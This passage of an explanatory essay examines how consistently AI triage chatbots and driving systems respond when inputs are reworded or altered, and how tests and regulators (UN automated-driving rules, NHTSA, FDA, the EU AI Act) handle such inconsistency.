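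Some evidence suggests that the conditional advice would have worked for ketoacidosis. In the other version of the case, which includes the patient's glucose and ketone results, all six models recommended the emergency department in every free-text run. A patient who took and reported these readings would probably have received the right advice, but one who had no meter, or who stopped reading after "get seen today", might not have gone to the emergency department in time.

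The judges were also a source of inconsistency because they labeled the same answers differently. When six models answered the ketoacidosis case in its original wording without the letter format, one judge counted one of the six answers as an emergency recommendation and the other counted five. Across the four emergency cases under the same conditions, the under-triage rate was 46% by the first judge's labels and 25% by the second's.

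This partly supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' choice. They do not appear to have replied publicly to the re-evaluation, but the journal's *Peer Review File* shows that they had already answered a similar objection. A reviewer suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words and then mapping the answers to the four levels. The researchers kept the letters because mapping would have required subjective interpretation, and they listed the restriction as a limitation. They had not tested any other prompt, so they could not tell how much the letters affected the result.

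### Why neither broad conclusion follows

The re-evaluation does not show that the models are safe. Even with the original prompt, they under-triaged the emergency cases in 8 of 48 responses, and they did poorly in every format on the asthma case without test results. A single physician checked a small sample of free-text answers and rated 20 of 23 as safe, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of safety.

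They also did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. They used other models through a programming interface, and a finished product may have different instructions and safeguards. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health got 80.0% of the 60 basic cases right, close to the six models' 81.8%, and under-triaged one of the four emergencies. That rate is the fairest comparison with their 17%, but it comes from only four responses.

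The 50% failure rate in emergencies comes from four cases and changes a lot with the mix of emergencies, the answer format and the judge, so it doesn't show that such models fail in half of emergencies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably be no better, because patients leave out information. Their data only partly support this. Including test results raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but the under-triage rate for emergencies was higher with test results (56%) than without (47%). Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real patient can answer follow-up questions. Neither study allowed a conversation, so neither can show whether real use would be better.

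Some differences between formats also reflect a flaw in the model rather than in the test. A model that recommends emergency care when it answers in prose, but a later appointment when it chooses a lettered option, is inconsistent because the patient is equally ill both times. This inconsistency may never affect someone who is chatting with the model, but it could matter a great deal to a clinic that builds the model into a form with four tick-boxes.

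### Misleading remarks and missing crisis banners

Two of the original findings are harder to explain by the answer format, because the format stayed the same throughout. The first is that ChatGPT Health's advice shifted from its baseline more often when a relative or friend made a misleading remark. In the cases where physicians accepted two letters, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without such a remark and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, a fourfold increase. The study's odds ratio of 11.7 does not mean that a shift was 12 times as likely. That figure comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same case, while the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

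Most of these shifts were probably harmless, because 30 of the 32 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Only 21 of the 40 shifts overall were toward less urgent care. Some of the remarks raised false alarms instead of offering reassurance, which may explain some of the shifts toward more urgent care. In cases with a single right answer, the remarks had no significant effect.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' main replication left the remarks out, so it could not test this effect. A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests the effect can be severe. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each received all 16 original variants of the ketoacidosis case, without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all eight variants without a misleading remark, but in only one of the eight that included such a remark. A friend's opinion can change a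 model's advice even in an emergency, though this seems to depend on the model.

The second finding concerns a banner linking to a suicide crisis line that ChatGPT Health can display. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. For another patient, it appeared in 7 of 16 variants without results and all 16 with them. Normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer, so the outputs were clearly inconsistent. But the exam-style wording might have affected how often the banner appeared, and only a test with ordinary messages could show whether patients faced the same problem.

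### Artificial weather and simulated roads

Driving tests that use generated weather or edited images raise the same question. A fault found this way may be real, or the model may be reacting to something no camera would record, such as an odd texture in the artificial fog. Similar failure rates in real and generated fog would not show which is the case, because the failures could occur in different scenes.

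Suppose a team records the same 1,000 scenes in clear weather and in real fog, then adds computer-generated fog to the clear recordings. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Real fog changes the output | Real fog does not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated fog changes the output | 20 | 30 |
| Generated fog does not change it | 30 | 920 |

The flip rate is 5% in both generated and real fog. Each produces 50 faults, but only 20 of them occur in both. The artificial test is still useful, since a scene that fails it is eight times as likely as the average scene to fail in real fog, but it can't replace real recordings. The comparison is hard to do well on public roads, because the traffic will have changed by the time the fog arrives. A test track with parked cars and dummies would make it easier.

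Most experiments that tested steering and driving models on generated weather, such as DeepRoad, lack this kind of matched comparison. Fewer than half of the images edited to match traffic rules passed validity checks, which gives a rough idea of the problem. Artificial changes can also be too mild. The skin-cancer models gave inconsistent outputs more often on real repeat photographs than on artificially altered ones.

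Simulators have to reproduce how a scene looks, how the car moves and how other people behave, and they may do some of these better than others. Braking follows well-understood physics, and physical tests broadly agreed with Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash. Simulated images are more doubtful, because some of the bad-weather failures in Miao and colleagues' simulations might come from the way the simulator draws rain and fog. Only real footage could show how many.

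Results from a physical vehicle and a simulated one can differ considerably. The monitors that Ayerdi and colleagues tested ranked differently on a small rover and a simulated car. But the two vehicles also had different steering models and tasks, so simulation may not explain the difference. Crash rates in simulation, like the 52% figure for emergencies, also depend on which scenes the testers choose.

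### Checking the test

Testers can measure how much a result depends on the format by changing one part of the format at a time. In the second part of the triage re-evaluation, which did this, neither patient-style wording nor free text lowered overall accuracy much by itself, but combining them did. Checking whether a change of format alters the ranking of models is also worthwhile. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 86.7% when it only had to choose a letter and 90.0% when Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to reason like a frontline clinician. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The researchers ran the new instructions only once per case, but a hospital choosing between the two models would want to know about a difference that large.

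Experts should confirm that rewritten inputs keep their meaning. In the same study, a physician who had not seen the models' answers compared all 60 rewrites with the originals and found that eight had changed the urgency or the content, four of them by softening signs of urgency. The researchers replaced all eight before the tests. If they had kept them, the test could have counted justified differences in output as inconsistency in up to 13% of the pairs. Driving tests need a similar check that added fog has not hidden a pedestrian.

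Testers also need to fix the scoring rule in advance, especially for conditional advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scores the recommendation that the answer ties to the symptoms the patient described, and ignores advice that depends on findings the patient did not mention. The rule is sensible, but it would count "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as less urgent advice when the patient hasn't measured them. A better test would let the model ask a follow-up question and give it a scripted reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment, and the ketoacidosis results suggest it could change the scores a good deal.

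Human variation is a useful baseline. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same triage level as physicians 53.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. ChatGPT-4o, a much older model than those in the re-evaluation, matched the physicians 76.1% of the time. A model that moves between neighbouring levels may therefore be no less consistent than the staff it would assist. The comparison is fairest when people judge both versions of each case, as the physicians did in the large study of reworded patient messages. Running the same input several times gives a baseline that is easier to obtain.

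Field data matches real use most closely. Developers can replay recorded drives through each new version of their software, so the images are real and someone can check the labels afterwards. Replaying recorded school-bus stops would have directly tested the Waymo update that made cars drive on too early. Replay has the same limits as other open-loop tests, so it works best for checking whether an object keeps its label or for catching the first wrong decision.

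Field data from triage services are more limited, and they show how much depends on what people do with the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The lowest rate may reflect a narrower definition that counted only potentially harmful cases. No study in the review reported a serious injury caused by AI triage. In one study, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere or not needed it, but others may have ignored correct advice. A test that checks only the model's answer would count those cases as successes.

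## How much must be shown before release

However realistic a test is, someone still has to decide how good the result must be before a company can release its system. Some people want regulators to set fixed pass marks, which for consistency could be a maximum flip rate on a standard set of input pairs. Others want the developer to write a safety case, have an assessor examine it, and monitor the system closely in service. International rules for driverless cars rely mostly on safety cases and monitoring, but allow regulators to run some tests of their own.

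### Arguments for and against pass marks

Consumer Reports (2026), a US non-profit that tests products, asked NHTSA for objective criteria when the agency sought comments on draft UN rules. The draft required an automated driving system to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports argues that this comparison is not enough without criteria that manufacturers can certify against and regulators can check. It also warns that a safety case without independent review could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough.

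Consumer Reports does not oppose safety cases, but it also wants enforceable standards and outside checks. In its December 2024 survey, 79% of US adults strongly or somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that driverless cars detect and respond to people and vehicles as well as a human driver would. This public support is not evidence that the test would prevent crashes.

A pass mark also needs rules about retries. Suppose a regulator allows at most 10 flips in 1,000 pairs of images. A model with a true flip rate of 0.7% would pass about 90% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about 12% of the time. But a developer allowed three attempts, each with new images, would have nearly a one-in-three chance of getting the worse model through.

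The main objection to pass marks is that a flip rate counts a harmless switch between "car" and "lorry" the same as a dangerous one. Developers can also train for a published test, and a test that suits a city taxi may be wrong for a motorway lorry. A safety case can be tailored to each system, but this also lets a developer say little about consistency. Pass marks probably work best for relations that are hard to dispute, such as the rule that rotating a photograph should not change a diagnosis.

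### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. The rules consist of two parallel texts. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, likely including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, including the US, China and Canada, can choose to turn into national law.

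The binding text, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on July 30 that the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. That means late January 2027 at the earliest, not in "roughly one month" as UN News reported.

Manufacturers will need a safety management system, a set of audited company processes for managing risk throughout a vehicle's life. They must also write a safety case, test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on its performance after release. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

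Regulators can still require demonstrations, audits or extra tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft template. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets the assessor choose test scenarios using the system's description and the claims in its safety case. The tests can be run in simulation and can go beyond the conditions the ADS was designed for. An assessor could therefore show the car the same pedestrian in sunshine and rain, or run one scene ten times, though the guidance doesn't appear to require either.

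The draft's numerical requirements are also fairly loose. It encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they use to test how the ADS falls back to a safe state, but a European Commission revision removed references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. By contrast, the draft encourages manufacturers to provide calculations for tests involving human participants. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers may choose how to apply the "competent and careful" comparison, with no single approach considered better.

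One proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This would help with artificial weather, since an assessor would at least have a document to check for problems such as unrealistic fog.

In September 2026, the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Its concerns included reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, and it proposed identifying the issues before considering amendments. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, reports a target of January 2029 for the last round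 of draft amendments.

### Model changes under the UN rules

Manufacturers have to keep the safety case up to date, so a system update that undermines one of its claims should prompt a review. It is less clear how large a change must be before a regulator looks again. In May 2026 the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for later work.

The Netherlands has proposed regulating vehicle AI mainly through company processes, including validation and control of changes. Its October 2026 presentation lists avoiding re-approval of model updates as one benefit. This has some appeal because re-approving every update could delay safety fixes. But Waymo's own release process missed the school-bus fault, and a rule that relies on such processes would leave companies to find similar faults themselves.

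Monitoring after release gives regulators another chance to find faults. In a European Commission paper, researchers tested measures that might warn of crashes, using driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Both measures describe how the car moves, so they would not detect a label that flickers without affecting the car's path. That is reasonable for measuring danger, but these measures could miss a fault that has not yet occurred in a scene where it would be dangerous.

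Some governments combine safety cases with additional tests. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes a Chinese standard that takes effect on July 1, 2027. The standard requires a review of the company, an audit of its safety documents, and third-party tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads. An existing EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also supplements prescribed tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation.

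### Recalls in the United States

US law doesn't require federal approval before a company sells a car. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force. Under this system, NHTSA can act on a wide range of defects that it didn't predict, but an inconsistency is usually found only after the public has been exposed to it. A recall also works only if the remedy does, and Waymo's school-bus violations continued after its fix.

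NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asks for comments on the UN template. If the template is adopted, the US would be expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of it, or explain in writing why it cannot. On July 31 NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and validation. Comments are open until July 31, 2027, so final guidance is probably some way off.

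NHTSA also wants to renew its incident-reporting rules with lighter requirements that focus on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wanted fuller reports, including miles driven and any use of remote assistance. None of these changes appears to require a consistency test before sale.

### Medical devices and planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. For most of these, the maker had to show that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, including in its performance tests.

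The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what makers should submit and treats repeatability and reproducibility as part of validating a device's performance. A maker of a breast-screening AI might therefore run the same image twice, then compare its results on images from different scanners or sites. These recommendations are not binding, and makers can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

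FDA does not seem to have finalized the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which covered the year that ended on September 30, 2026, put the final version on the lower-priority B-list.

FDA normally expects a new submission when a maker changes a device significantly, which is awkward for developers who keep retraining their software. A 2022 law therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan. FDA's August 2025 guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the methods for making and testing them. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

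For example, a maker could plan to retrain its AI on images from new scanners and to release an update only if sensitivity stays above 90% and no more than 2% of repeat images get conflicting results. This is a sensible compromise between fixed pass marks and safety arguments. The maker chooses limits that suit the device, but the FDA reviews them before anyone knows whether the update will meet them. The choice of limits matters a lot, because a plan that covers only average accuracy could allow an update that misdiagnoses patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly.

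### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, comes closer to covering inconsistent outputs explicitly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to remain so consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Developers can meet this duty partly through backups and fail-safe plans, and they must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

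The article sets no maximum flip rate and does not define "inconsistencies", so standards bodies and assessors will have to decide how much developers must show before release. A developer could reasonably argue that a backup makes some variation acceptable.

High-risk systems include those for emergency patient triage and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for cars. As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply to triage systems from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

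### Regression testing of updates

Regression testing checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The developer keeps a set of cases, runs the old and new versions on all of them, and examines the cases where the results differ. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
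| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The updated version fails on 30 cases that the old one got right. The negative flip rate is therefore 3% (30 of 1,000 cases), or 3.3% if calculated, as Sheng and Lu do, over only the 900 cases that the old version got right. More than a third of the updated version's 80 errors are new, which the two accuracy figures alone would not show.

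Whether to release the update depends on which 30 cases it broke. Suppose 12 of them are among 20 scenes with a stopped school bus, all of which the old version handled correctly. Accuracy in those scenes falls from 100% to 40% while overall accuracy improves. In a screening service, 30 newly missed cancers could easily outweigh 50 fewer false alarms.

Using the same cases for both versions also gives a more precise estimate of the improvement. Here the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. If the developer had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5. That range includes zero, so the developer could not rule out that the update made no difference.

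The comparison can also save labelling work. If the outputs are yes or no, the two versions must disagree on every new failure. Experts need to judge only the 80 cases where they disagree to find all 30 new failures, even if nobody has labelled the other 920. The comparison does not detect the 50 cases that both versions get wrong.

Some of the 30 failures may come from ordinary variation between runs, which a developer can check by running the old version again. If it fails on 10 of the 900 cases it got right the first time, roughly a third of the 30 failures may have nothing to do with the update.

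A release rule could allow no new failures in a set of especially dangerous scenes and require an overall improvement elsewhere. This seems more workable than forbidding all new failures, which would block many good updates, perhaps including this one. The dangerous set must be large enough to put a useful limit on the failure rate. By the 3/n rule, a new version that handles 300 varied school-bus scenes without a failure probably fails in fewer than 1% of similar scenes. With only 20 scenes, that limit would be about 15%.

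### Faults that the rules could miss

An assessor's track test could have exposed the Tempe fault without anyone counting label changes, because Uber's car might well have hit a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road at night. But someone would have had to choose that scenario. Uber had not designed its software to expect jaywalkers, and if its safety case had also left them out, an assessor who relied heavily on it might not have tested for them. Third-party tests depend less on what the developer thought of when someone else sets the scenarios, as in China.

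Waymo's school-bus fault would have been harder to catch because an update introduced it. Under the UN rules, an assessor might not have tested the car again before the update was released. In-service reports should have revealed the problem eventually, as they did in the US, but none of these rules clearly requires a regression test with stopped school buses before release.

In medicine, a reproducibility test before sale can cover only the equipment that exists at the time. Later mammography software roughly tripled one AI's recall rate, a change that only monitoring in hospitals would catch. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure devices' real-world performance.

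Chatbots that advise patients may get no such review. The FDA has no authority over software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, and as of June 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. Under current US device rules, it is mostly up to the company, or outside researchers like those who tested ChatGPT Health, to find out whether a chatbot's advice changes when a patient rewords a message.
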